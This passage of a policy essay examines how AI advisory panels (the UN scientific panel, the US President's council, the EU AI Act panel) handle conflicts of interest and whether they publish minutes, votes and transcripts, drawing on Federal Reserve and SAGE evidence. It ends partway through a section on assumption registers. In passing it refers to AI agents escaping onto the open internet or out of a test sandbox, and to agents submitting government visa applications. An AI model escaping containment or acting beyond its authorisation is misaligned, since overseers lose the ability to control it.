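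The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a stricter design, with a central committee of experts who had no direct ties to industry or government. That would have excluded the company employees, and probably also the Japanese member, Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The case for keeping company employees depends on what each one knows. Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, a subject close to catastrophic risk. The member from Microsoft runs a laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and charities, and his experience is probably more useful to the panel's work on AI's benefits. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that Europe's regulator is questioning, so the four industry members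 have not given it inside knowledge of either.

According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence during the negotiations over the panel's design. The richer countries largely prevailed, and no government or UN official has to approve the panel's findings. Some political pressure remains. At the appointment vote, Ukraine, which abstained, raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. The General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review in its 2027–28 session. The review falls before the present members' terms end, so they will be writing reports for states that can close the panel.

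The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions were made public. When Guterres presented his list, a journalist asked how an organisation that expected to run out of money in July could pay for the panel. According to the United Nations, Guterres answered that he had no doubt funding would be found. The preliminary report names as contributors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by eBay's founder.

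The secretariat is another source of dependence. Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for technology, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinate it, and two other UN agencies supply staff. Oweke reports that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job because UN bodies with overlapping responsibilities for AI compete for money and mandates. The UN responds that the secretariat provides logistical and other support at the panel's request and does not direct the science.

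A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of these arrangements, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the panel's report named its donors without giving the amounts, any conditions, or the split between cash and in-kind support. The panel's report also included no declarations of interests by individual members. The researchers added that these omissions were not evidence of capture, meaning control of the panel by those it should assess.

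Their remedies include a published declaration for every member and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal (withdrawal from an item in which a member has a stake). They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular output, and they want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. They also ask the panel to publish its method, summaries of its meetings and its members' disagreements.

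Published declarations would be the easiest of these to introduce, because the members already have to disclose their interests to the UN. Pooled funding may be harder, since some donors give to influence what a body studies and might give less to a common fund. The critics themselves disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that their laboratory depends on grants from the EU and a Swedish foundation.

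The UN's defence, published before this criticism, is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any interest that could create a conflict, which helps keep their advice impartial. This is a reasonable start, but outsiders do not see the disclosures and so cannot use them, and the resolution does not specify what happens after a member discloses a serious interest. According to Oweke, the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out such rules without guidance from governments.

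In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. No published UN statement or second news outlet appears to have confirmed either claim, so neither can carry much weight in judging the panel. Public declarations of interest would have let readers check the alleged ties quickly.

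The panel's priorities raise the question of whether its members share an outlook. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and asked for an explanation of how the panel had ranked its topics. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* traces one of the report's definitions to co-chair Yoshua Bengio's concern with existential risk, and describes warnings about such risk as free advertising for the industry.

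Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. If the panel's publication reaches the same conclusion about loss of control as that report, a minister should not treat the two as fully independent confirmations. A panel might still emphasise catastrophe because the evidence warrants it, and Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist known for her work on disinformation.

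### The President's council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is at the other extreme. Trump named its first 13 members on 25 March 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* lists among them Sergey Brin, a founder of Google; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia; and Lisa Su of its competitor AMD. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz are both from the software company Oracle. Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg are investors, and two other members run nuclear energy companies. The only academic is John Martinis, a physicist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2025.

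The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised to appoint more soon. It is unclear whether any appointments have followed. The White House page on the council, dated 26 October 2026, still introduces it with the appointment of its first members.

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, said nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would advise on. R&D World, which quotes her, adds that Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. It also compares the council with President Biden's, on which 20 of the 30 members belonged to the US National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies.

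David Sacks, one of the council's two co-chairs, called the members "the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology", according to RTTNews' *David Sacks And Michael Kratsios Named Co-chairs Of PCAST* (2026). A better reason to appoint executives than their eminence is that they know what their companies plan to build, how much computing power they have ordered and what a new rule would cost, which outsiders often learn a year later. They can also act on advice in their own firms immediately. Presidents of both parties have appointed such people, and Su also served on Biden's council.

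These advantages are greater for industrial policy than for catastrophic risk. Chief executives seldom read the logs of a failed safety test, and the council includes neither the engineers who do nor anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic. The risk report that the Super Intelligence Force has commissioned will therefore come from a group with very large stakes and, as far as its membership shows, little direct experience of the incidents that made the report urgent. Members could ask their staff for help, but the staff work for the same companies.

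American law only loosely limits conflicts of interest on federal advisory committees. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires these committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce that requirement. A separate criminal statute bars officials, including the part-time ones who serve on many committees, from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances. The ban does not cover broad questions of policy, and the government can waive it. A member could therefore own a large share of an AI company and still advise the President on whether the country should slow AI down.

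### Ways of managing interests

Bodies that cannot avoid conflicts can handle them in several ways. The table's entries for the three older organisations draw on the comparison by Tucker and colleagues.

| Body | How members declare interests | Who can see the declarations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Individual forms | Anyone, in a searchable database | Tucker and colleagues |
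| World Health Organization (WHO) | Disclosure ahead of meetings and reports | Varies with the meeting | Tucker and colleagues |
| IPCC | Individual forms | A standing committee, in confidence | Tucker and colleagues |
| UN panel on AI | Disclosure on nomination, then continuously | The UN; the panel's first report included none | UN General Assembly |
| EU panel on AI | Individual declarations | Anyone | AI Act |

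A public register of interests lets journalists and rivals find conflicts that officials have missed. It also makes members' finances public, which may put off good candidates. Confidential review keeps those finances private and may encourage members to disclose more, but the public then has to trust the reviewers.

The influenza pandemic of 2009 showed how quickly that trust can fail. The WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) then reported that experts who had helped to write the WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs. After months of suspicion in the newspapers, a review found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticised its handling of disclosure.

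The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to publish their declarations of interests. The AI Office must have procedures for preventing and managing conflicts. These rules are much stricter than the UN's, although the independence requirement covers providers but not foundations that fund AI research. The Act also makes the Office responsible for managing the conflicts of people who may need to criticise the Office.

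Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict that concerns one item. For example, an EU adviser who had recently worked for Anthropic could withdraw from a discussion of its models and stay for everything else. But in a vote on an alert, recusal would count in the company's favour, as any other absence does. The Commission could fix this by requiring a majority of only the members eligible to vote.

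Recusal would hardly work on the President's council. If every member with a stake in AI had to withdraw from an item on AI regulation, the council would lose the people who make AI chips, rent out computing power and finance AI start-ups. Even the heads of the nuclear companies might question whether they should take part, since they hope to supply data centres.

A cooling-off period requires people to wait between working for a company and advising on it. The European Medicines Agency generally uses three years, with longer restrictions for some senior roles. Three years suits medicine better than AI, because a researcher who left a developer in 2023 has never worked on anything like the models of 2026. Requiring advisers to sell all their shares but wait less time would keep their knowledge more current.

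Few bodies impose a cooling-off period after service, when a company might reward a helpful adviser. In *Hidden conflicts?*, Charles Piller (2018) traced payments to 107 doctors who had voted on FDA committees. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 from the maker of a drug their committee had endorsed or from a competitor, and 26 of those received more than $100,000. Companies seek out leading specialists anyway, so the payments do not prove that votes were exchanged for money, but advisers may have future payments in mind when they vote.

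Appointment rules are meant to limit a panel's dependence on governments. An open call widens the choice of candidates and makes it harder for an official to appoint only friends, although whoever draws up the final list keeps most of the power. Staggered terms limit what any one government or Secretary-General can do with that power. If a third of the seats came up each year, replacing a majority would take two rounds of appointments. The UN panel's terms are not staggered; all 40 end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara. The Assembly could replace every member at once, and even an Assembly that supported the panel might lose its accumulated experience.

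The most direct way out of the dilemma is to let people with conflicts of interest share their knowledge without taking part in decisions. The FDA's drug committees include an industry representative who speaks but does not vote. The WHO's cancer research agency invites specialists with conflicts to share what they know, but does not let them write the key passages or help classify a substance. The UN system has put some executives in a separate body from its scientists. Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, would co-chair an AI commission whose members include the chief executive of Amazon. The separation is incomplete, since Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the scientific panel.

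Expert witnesses also have a weakness, because a company usually chooses them and its lawyers help prepare them. A panel could ask for people by role instead. After the Hugging Face attack, the most useful witness would have been someone from the team that noticed the agents on the open internet in May.

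## Whether to publish minutes, votes and transcripts

Someone from the team that noticed OpenAI's agents on the open internet could tell a panel a great deal, but people outside the room would learn of it only if the panel published a record. Records differ in how much they reveal and how soon they come out. A body can publish its agenda without releasing a transcript, or name the people who attended while keeping its papers confidential.

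### What a body can publish, and when

| Record | What an outsider learns from it | Main worry about publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Which questions the body took up | A company gets notice that advisers are looking at it |
| Attendance | Who was in the room, including officials and company staff | Lobbying or threats against members |
| Papers | The evidence and calculations members had in front of them | Trade secrets and details an attacker could use |
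| Minutes | A summary of the discussion and conclusions, usually without speakers' names | The writer may smooth over a dispute |
| Votes by name | Who supported the conclusion | Pressure from employers or governments |
| Transcript | Nearly everything, with speakers named | Members may stop thinking aloud |

A body can release its minutes, votes and transcripts live, within weeks or after years. At the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, the rate-setting Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) announces each decision and the votes the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases transcripts after about five years.

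A live broadcast lets critics object before a government acts, but it may also alert an attacker to an unfixed flaw. Minutes published within weeks usually come out soon enough to affect policy. A transcript released after five years mainly helps historians. If an AI panel had met in December 2021, its transcript would be released now and would cover systems that came before ChatGPT.

### The case for publication

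Outsiders can find mistakes that a panel has missed. Suppose advisers conclude that a model's safeguards fail about once in a hundred attempts and publish the test data. A researcher elsewhere might notice that the testers wrote all their prompts in English, and find that the safeguards fail far more often in Zulu. This works only if someone outside has the skill to check the work and the record includes data or methods to check. A minute stating that members considered the safeguards adequate includes neither. Outside scrutiny is therefore a much stronger reason to publish papers than to publish transcripts.

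The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public. The Associated Press pointed this out when it reported that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had stopped publishing.

A public record also helps people tell advice from decisions. If the advice is public and dated, anyone can check a minister's claim to have followed the scientists, and the scientists are less likely to be blamed for a policy they opposed. But an official who expects publication may ask for advice by telephone, or ask only questions with convenient answers. Voters may also treat every departure from the advice as a scandal, although ministers have to weigh drawbacks that the advisers never considered. To tell advice from decisions, readers need the conclusion, the date and some idea of how much members disagreed, but they seldom need to know who said what.

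The remaining argument for publishing transcripts is that members prepare better when outsiders will read what they say. In a private meeting, a member who hasn't read an incident report can just agree with the others, but readers of a transcript would notice how vague their remarks were. Economists call this the discipline effect. It depends on members caring what readers think of them and on readers being able to recognise good preparation.

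### The case against publication

The best-known argument against publication is the one Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made to Congress in 1993. He said that members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) tested new ideas on each other and rejected many of them, and that they could not do so if half-finished thoughts would soon become public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, 2018).

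Visser and Swank's *On Committees of Experts* (2007) presents a mathematical model of why experts might behave this way. Each committee member has some private information about whether a project is worthwhile. Members discuss the project and then vote. They want to make the right choice, but they also want outsiders to think they are well informed. Well-informed people tend to reach the same view, so outsiders take open disagreement as a sign that somebody on the committee is poorly informed. Members therefore present a united front, even after a fierce argument in private.

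In the model, concern for reputation also makes the unconventional choice more attractive, because a committee that departs from what everyone expected appears to know something others do not. An AI panel worried about its reputation would therefore not necessarily become more cautious. If everyone expected it to recommend further monitoring, it might gain more credit by agreeing on a dramatic recommendation.

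Whether members conform or posture may depend on how well they know their own ability. In the theory Hansen and colleagues summarise, experts who are unsure of their ability tend to stay close to the group to avoid being the only one who was wrong, while those who know how good they are may exaggerate their differences to stand out. Publication strengthens both tendencies, so publishing a transcript could make a young researcher speak less and a famous one overstate disagreements.

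Members who want to hide a disagreement might also settle it in telephone calls beforehand and hold a short, harmonious meeting for the record. The public then learns less than it would from honest minutes, and members who were not on the calls lose their say. Laurence Meyer, a Federal Reserve governor from 1996, recalled that the chairman used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Meyer arrived after the Fed had agreed to publish transcripts, so we cannot tell from his account whether the transcripts were the reason for the visits.

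### The Federal Reserve's accidental experiment

Most bodies that open their meetings do so because their members already favour openness, so it is hard to isolate the effect of publication. At the Federal Reserve, the move to publication came from outside and surprised most of the people it affected.

Fed staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Before recording over the tapes, they typed up nearly word-for-word transcripts, which they kept. Members thought the staff just erased the tapes. In the autumn of 1993, Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, pressed the Fed to explain what records it had. Most FOMC members learned of the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It did not formally extend the policy to new meetings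 until February 1995, but from November 1993 members assumed that the public would one day read what they said.

Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they learned that they were not speaking privately. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the change to study whether publicity discourages dissent. Formal votes were little help, because the FOMC was nearly always unanimous or close to it. Meade had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded, in 1,205 cases, whether a member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or argued for a higher or lower interest rate. Members disagreed far more often in discussion than in the vote, and they voiced less disagreement once they knew about the transcripts.

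The economy also changed between the two periods, so members may have disagreed less because there was less to disagree about. Hansen and colleagues tried to address this by comparing newer members with veterans. Both groups faced the same economy at every meeting, but newer members still had reputations to build, so publication should have affected them more.

They used software to count words, questions and numbers, and to sort the discussion into 40 topics according to which words occurred together. The main analysis covered the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, over the four years before and the four years after. They also separated the two main parts of each meeting. Members first gave views on the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. Greenspan then proposed a policy, and the others responded largely without preparation.

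The table gives changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The last column shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed.

| Part of the meeting | Measure | Change for all members | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers cited | +53% | +48% |
| Policy | Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Policy | Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
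| Policy | Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Policy | Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Policy | Predicted chance of agreeing with Greenspan | No clear change | +3.5% |

Members made longer speeches with more figures and asked each other fewer questions. In the first part of the meeting, newcomers raised a wider range of subjects than before, which suggests they had prepared more. In the second part, they kept to a narrower range and spoke less often. Relative to a veteran, a newcomer made about 1.6 fewer statements per meeting and asked half a question less.

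The evidence that newcomers held back is stronger than the evidence that they pretended to agree. Their chance of agreeing with Greenspan, as predicted from their choice of topics, rose by only about three percentage points. When the researchers applied the same method to Meade's hand-coded record of dissent, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues built an influence score, similar to the method Google first used to rank web pages. Members scored highly if their colleagues later took up the subjects they had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This is a reasonable reading, but the score measures influence over the subjects of debate and does not show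 whether the FOMC set interest rates any better.

After 1993, the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions and made the average fall in statements look larger than it was. The researchers also ran a placebo test, pretending that the change had happened in October 1990. Most of the effects were absent, as they should have been. But the estimated effect on newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion was about as large as in the real experiment, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some of the apparent improvement in preparation may therefore have come from a trend already under way.

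The evidence on private meetings is indirect. The Fed's governors share offices in Washington and can easily talk before a meeting, whereas the presidents of its regional banks work in other cities. The effects grew when the researchers looked only at the presidents, but they should have shrunk if the governors' private talks had produced them. This makes it less likely that the changes came from members moving the debate into private meetings, though some members may still have done so.

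Publishing votes alone would have revealed little of this. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) reports that FOMC members persistently disagree about how many jobs are lost in bringing inflation down, yet the chair's unusual power helps the committee appear united. A published unanimous vote by an AI panel could hide similar disagreements about, for example, how often an escaped agent could copy itself.

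### Controlled tests and a compromise

Laboratory experiments can isolate effects that are hard to separate in historical records. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Fehrler and Hughes modelled a committee whose members have information of differing quality and want to seem competent. They then had volunteers play the members under three rules. An observer could see only the group's decision, the decision and the individual votes, or the decision, the votes and the discussion.

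Openness made the groups worse at pooling what their members knew, in both discussion and voting, and it sharply changed their error rates. But the volunteers shared more under full openness than the model predicted, so people may be somewhat more candid than the theory assumes. Because the experimenters gave the volunteers their information and nobody had to prepare for weeks beforehand, the experiment could detect the harm that Greenspan feared but not the benefit that Hansen and colleagues found.

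The Bank of England faced the same choice in 2014 and asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review its practice. The Bank's rate-setting committee discussed the economy freely on one day, and on a later day members explained their positions and voted. Warsh recommended that the free discussion stay off the record and that the Bank publish transcripts of the decision meeting after eight years. He also proposed releasing the minutes with the decision. The Bank accepted this compromise.

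The evidence from the Fed supports Warsh's principle, which was to record the set speeches and leave the argument unrecorded. At the Fed, members gave prepared remarks on the economy first and argued about policy afterwards, and it was the discussion of policy that suffered while the discussion of the economy improved. At the Bank the argument came first, which is why Warsh protected the discussion of the economy instead. The principle's drawback is that members can call anything awkward part of the argument.

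President Trump later chose Warsh to lead the Fed. Ellen Meade, whose coding of dissent underlies much of this research, told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that she expected him to seek more open debate in the Fed's meetings.

### SAGE and the Covid-19 pandemic

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) tried both secrecy and publication within a few months. The government convenes SAGE for a particular emergency, usually under the government's chief scientific adviser, and chooses participants to suit the subject. SAGE first met in this form for the 2009 influenza pandemic. For several later emergencies, such as the 2015 Nepal earthquake, it met only one to five times, and few people outside government took much notice of the meetings.

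In early 2020, ministers told the public that they were following the science on Covid-19, but the government did not publish SAGE's minutes or the names of its attendees. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said the government's security advisers had recommended withholding the names. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told Parliament that anonymity protected scientists from lobbying.

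In April, The Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, and a colleague had attended the advisory group's meetings. The government replied that Cummings was not a member. Some participants thought he had influenced the discussion, but outsiders could not judge this without a record. Publishing the attendance list from the beginning would have raised the question of his attendance two months earlier and from an official source, though it would not have settled whether he should have been there.

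The government published a list of participants on 4 May. It left out officials and two people who had refused permission. The list included Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who took part in a personal capacity as a data scientist.

At about the same time, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which met in public. Vallance warned the group that its name would confuse people. Some scientists belonged both to its subgroups and to official ones, and officials worried that confidential papers might reach Independent SAGE. By July, it was urging the government to try to eliminate the virus, which was a more ambitious goal than the official one. King might have started such a group anyway, but secrecy gave him a good reason. The public then had to choose between two bodies with nearly the same name.

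The government began publishing SAGE's minutes at the end of May 2020. On 21 September, SAGE advised ministers to consider several measures immediately, including a short lockdown. The minutes of that meeting came out three weeks later, on 12 October, hours after the prime minister had announced a milder system of local restrictions. They showed that the government had chosen not to follow part of the advice, but they came out too late for readers to use them to argue for a different choice before ministers decided. The minutes also gave SAGE's agreed position without attributing views to individuals, so they revealed little about how much the scientists had disagreed.

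In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) called the response of the UK's four governments often "too little, too late". The second report, known as Module 2, covered how they made their main decisions. It recommended open recruitment of experts to SAGE, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). Open recruitment partly answers the complaint about secrecy, because scientists who can see how to join have less reason to suspect that officials picked a friendly group.

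In its response, the UK government said it had changed its guidance so that the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland can observe SAGE from the start of an emergency. Letting them observe is also a form of disclosure, though only to another government. Observers hear the discussion without delay, including the disagreements that minutes leave out. An EU or UN panel could offer observer seats to governments that cannot afford their own experts, if its members would still speak freely in front of officials.

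Minutes and observers are of little help if the advisers never state their assumptions. The Inquiry's first report had already criticised British plans for assuming that the next pandemic would be influenza.

### What American law requires

Openness has been the default for most outside advisers in the United States since 1972, when Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). A committee covered by the law must announce its meetings in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It must let the public attend unless an official invokes one of the law's grounds for closing a meeting, and people may also submit statements or, within limits, speak. The committee must keep detailed minutes, certified by the chair, that list those present and accurately describe what members discussed and concluded. The public can also ask for working papers, drafts and reports,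 subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law.

FACA does not require a transcript or name-by-name votes. It also generally lets a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee meet in private, a well-known gap that allows members to move most of their work into the subcommittee and use the open meeting to approve the result.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) exempts any committee made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. It covers the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology because most of the council's members come from outside government. As far as its membership is known, the Super Intelligence Force is exempt, since the four leaders listed in CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) all hold federal office.

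The Force is also supposed to consult AI companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators. Meeting them would probably not bring it under FACA. In 2005, a federal appeals court considered an energy task force led by Vice-President Dick Cheney, which critics suspected of treating oil executives as members. The court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote, or a veto where the group works by consensus. An executive could therefore attend every meeting of the Force and argue for a particular rule without making FACA apply. FACA would also let Jay Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, exempt advisory committees that his office sets up or uses, if he decided that national security required it.

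There is a good argument for the exemption, since officials need to talk to one another before they agree on a policy, and Congress can question them afterwards. But it is odd that FACA applies to the council writing the risk report and not to the Force, which is drawing up the recommendations to the President on how to oversee AI.

The public has learned about the Force's work mostly from announcements and interviews. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton explained on a television programme in October why the Force was considering mandatory incident reports, citing Anthropic AI agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. He also wanted talks between government and companies to be "candid and comprehensive". After the Force met the companies in December, the White House announced that an independent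 committee, which would judge whether the companies were keeping to their voluntary accord, should first meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

These statements are useful, but they contain only what the administration chose to release. Minutes of the discussion on incident reports could show whether an official had argued against making them mandatory, and why. Trump could choose to order the Force to publish minutes. Its members are from government and don't have to build careers as independent experts, so publication might reduce their candour less than it would that of a panel of academics. Some companies, though, might say less if they expected their remarks to be published.

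### What the EU panel must publish

The European Commission's regulation on the AI Act scientific panel requires it to work transparently, but the list of documents that must appear on its website is short. The secretariat has to publish:

- the members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, confidentiality and commitment;
- the panel's rules of procedure;
- its opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests;
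- who took part in its thematic hearings, and what conclusions came out of them.

It must publish these without undue delay. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) notes that the panel's working methods in the final regulation differ from those in the October 2024 draft, so older summaries can be misleading.

The list does not include agendas, minutes, votes or transcripts. The Commission has published its own accounts of the panel's meetings, which give the subjects and some of the guests, but it chooses what to include and has no duty to continue. The AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, on the panel's requests for company information and on its own decisions about them. The regulation does not require the Office to publish these reports.

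The gap matters most for qualified alerts. An alert needs 31 votes on a full panel of 60. Suppose members voted 28 to 17 to warn the AI Office about a model. The alert would fail although more than three fifths of those voting had supported it, and the regulation would not require anyone to tell the public that the vote had taken place. The panel could publish the totals some weeks later, leaving out the members' names and perhaps even the model's. That would show how close the alert had come to passing without exposing anyone to pressure.

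The panel could make some of these changes itself if the secretariat agreed. Its rules of procedure must put the duty of transparency into practice, and the panel could add to them a requirement to publish agendas and unattributed minutes. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and can lose their seats for breaking it, so a dissenting expert would have to be careful about giving a private account of a meeting.

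Hearings are another route to a public record. The chair can ask the secretariat to organise one if at least three members want it, and the participants and conclusions must then be made public. If the panel questioned a developer's engineers about a failed sandbox at a hearing, it would have to publish some record, which it would not have to do after an ordinary meeting. A company might refuse to attend a hearing for that reason, although its refusal would itself be informative.

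### From interest rates to AI catastrophe

The research on central banks is the best available evidence on publishing deliberations, but it comes mainly from one committee under one chairman, and AI panels do a different job.

Central bankers can soon check their forecasts against monthly inflation figures, but an adviser on AI catastrophe may never find out whether a forecast was right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 5 per cent. Four years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 0.96 on the first estimate and 0.81 on the second. Those years would favour the first expert by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, which is too little to discredit the second.

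This probably makes the pressure to conform worse. A lone dissenter on interest rates can hope that events will prove them right within a year or two, but a lone dissenter on AI can hope for that only if the disaster happens, and may look eccentric until then. The discipline effect could survive better, because readers of the Fed's transcripts could tell who had prepared from the evidence that members brought, without waiting for the inflation figures. Readers of an AI panel's record could do the same if they understood the evidence, but much of it would be confidential, and a transcript with the test results removed might make a careful adviser look as vague as a lazy one.

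AI panels also meet less often. The FOMC meets eight times a year, and its members receive detailed staff forecasts beforehand. The EU panel held only three meetings in its first six months. Most of such a panel's argument probably takes place in drafts and messages between meetings, so a transcript of the formal session would leave it out. Readers would learn more from successive drafts, or from reviewers' comments on them.

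At the Fed, publishing transcripts changed newcomers' behaviour most, and everyone on a recently appointed AI panel is a newcomer. If the pattern carried over, the improvement in preparation and the loss of free discussion would both be larger than the Fed's averages suggest. But many of these advisers are already well-known professors, and they may worry about a transcript no more than the Fed's veterans did. Those who hope to work for an AI company later have more reason to worry, because a developer could look up which of them had called its safeguards inadequate. This is a strong argument for leaving names out of minutes, at least for a few years.

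The evidence against publishing minutes is much weaker than the evidence against publishing transcripts. When Greenspan warned Congress about bland pronouncements, the Fed was already publishing a written summary of its meetings, and it continued to after 1993. The difference was that members now knew their exact words would be published under their names. A panel therefore cannot use the Fed's experience to justify withholding even an unattributed summary.

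## Recording assumptions, reasons and disagreement

An unattributed summary gives a panel's conclusion, but seldom the facts that would have changed it. Suppose the minutes of a meeting in April 2025 stated only that new rules for supervising AI agents could wait until 2028. A minister reading them a year later could not tell whether the advice depended on how fast agents were improving, how closely companies monitored them, or how long officials needed to draft the rules. If one of these had changed, the minister would not know whether to ask the panel again.

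### What an assumption register contains

An assumption register is a dated list of the premises behind a piece of advice. Each entry has six fields:

- the premise, worded so that it could turn out to be false;
- the evidence for it, including who produced that evidence;
- the panel's confidence in it;
- the owner, a member who keeps watch on it;
- the date on which the panel last checked it;
- the reopening event, which obliges the panel to reconsider any advice that depends on the premise.

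The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a similar method for the US Army around 1990 and called it assumption-based planning. Planners look for the assumptions most likely to make a plan fail, then choose "signposts", events that would show an assumption is failing. There is little hard evidence that plans made this way turn out better, so the case for a register depends mostly on what has gone wrong without one.

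The reopening event is the hardest field to fill in. According to the United Nations, policymakers who wait for clear evidence about AI may get it too late to use it. An entry that reopened only after a catastrophe would be useless, but an agent's escape from a test environment could work as the event because it may happen while there is still time to act. The wording also has to be specific, because members who liked the existing advice could always deny that "significant progress in AI" had happened.

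A register takes work, and a long one would soon go out of date, so a panel should include only the few premises that would change its advice if they proved false. Publishing the register also shows lobbyists which premises to attack, but this is less of a problem than it looks. Good evidence against a premise helps the panel, and if the evidence is bad, members can check the premise themselves.

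### Britain's influenza plan

British pandemic planning before Covid-19 depended on assumptions that nobody had to revisit. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners relied on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead rather than on stopping the disease from spreading. The government's 2017 public risk register treated other new diseases as minor by comparison, putting the likely toll of one at up to 100 deaths.

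Officials had reasons to doubt that the next pandemic would behave like influenza. Two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks abroad, and in 2016 English health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in an exercise called Alice. With a register, someone would have had to write the influenza assumption down, and South Korea's MERS outbreak of 2015 would have been a natural occasion to review it. Ministers might still have declined to pay for mass testing or quarantine, but they would have had to make that decision explicitly.

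The Inquiry also found that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, and that groupthink often undermined their advice. Groupthink, the tendency of a close group to stop questioning what all its members believe, can also weaken a register, because members who share an assumption may never think to write it down. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and bringing in "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the plans. An AI panel could ask such a team to draft its register by listing what must be true for each conclusion to hold.

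### A worked entry: how fast AI agents improve

Much advice on loss of control depends on how quickly AI agents are improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with the "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model several times on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

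METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first published in March 2025. The paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The horizon of o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, was around 110 minutes. A panel that met that month could have written the following entry.

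| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
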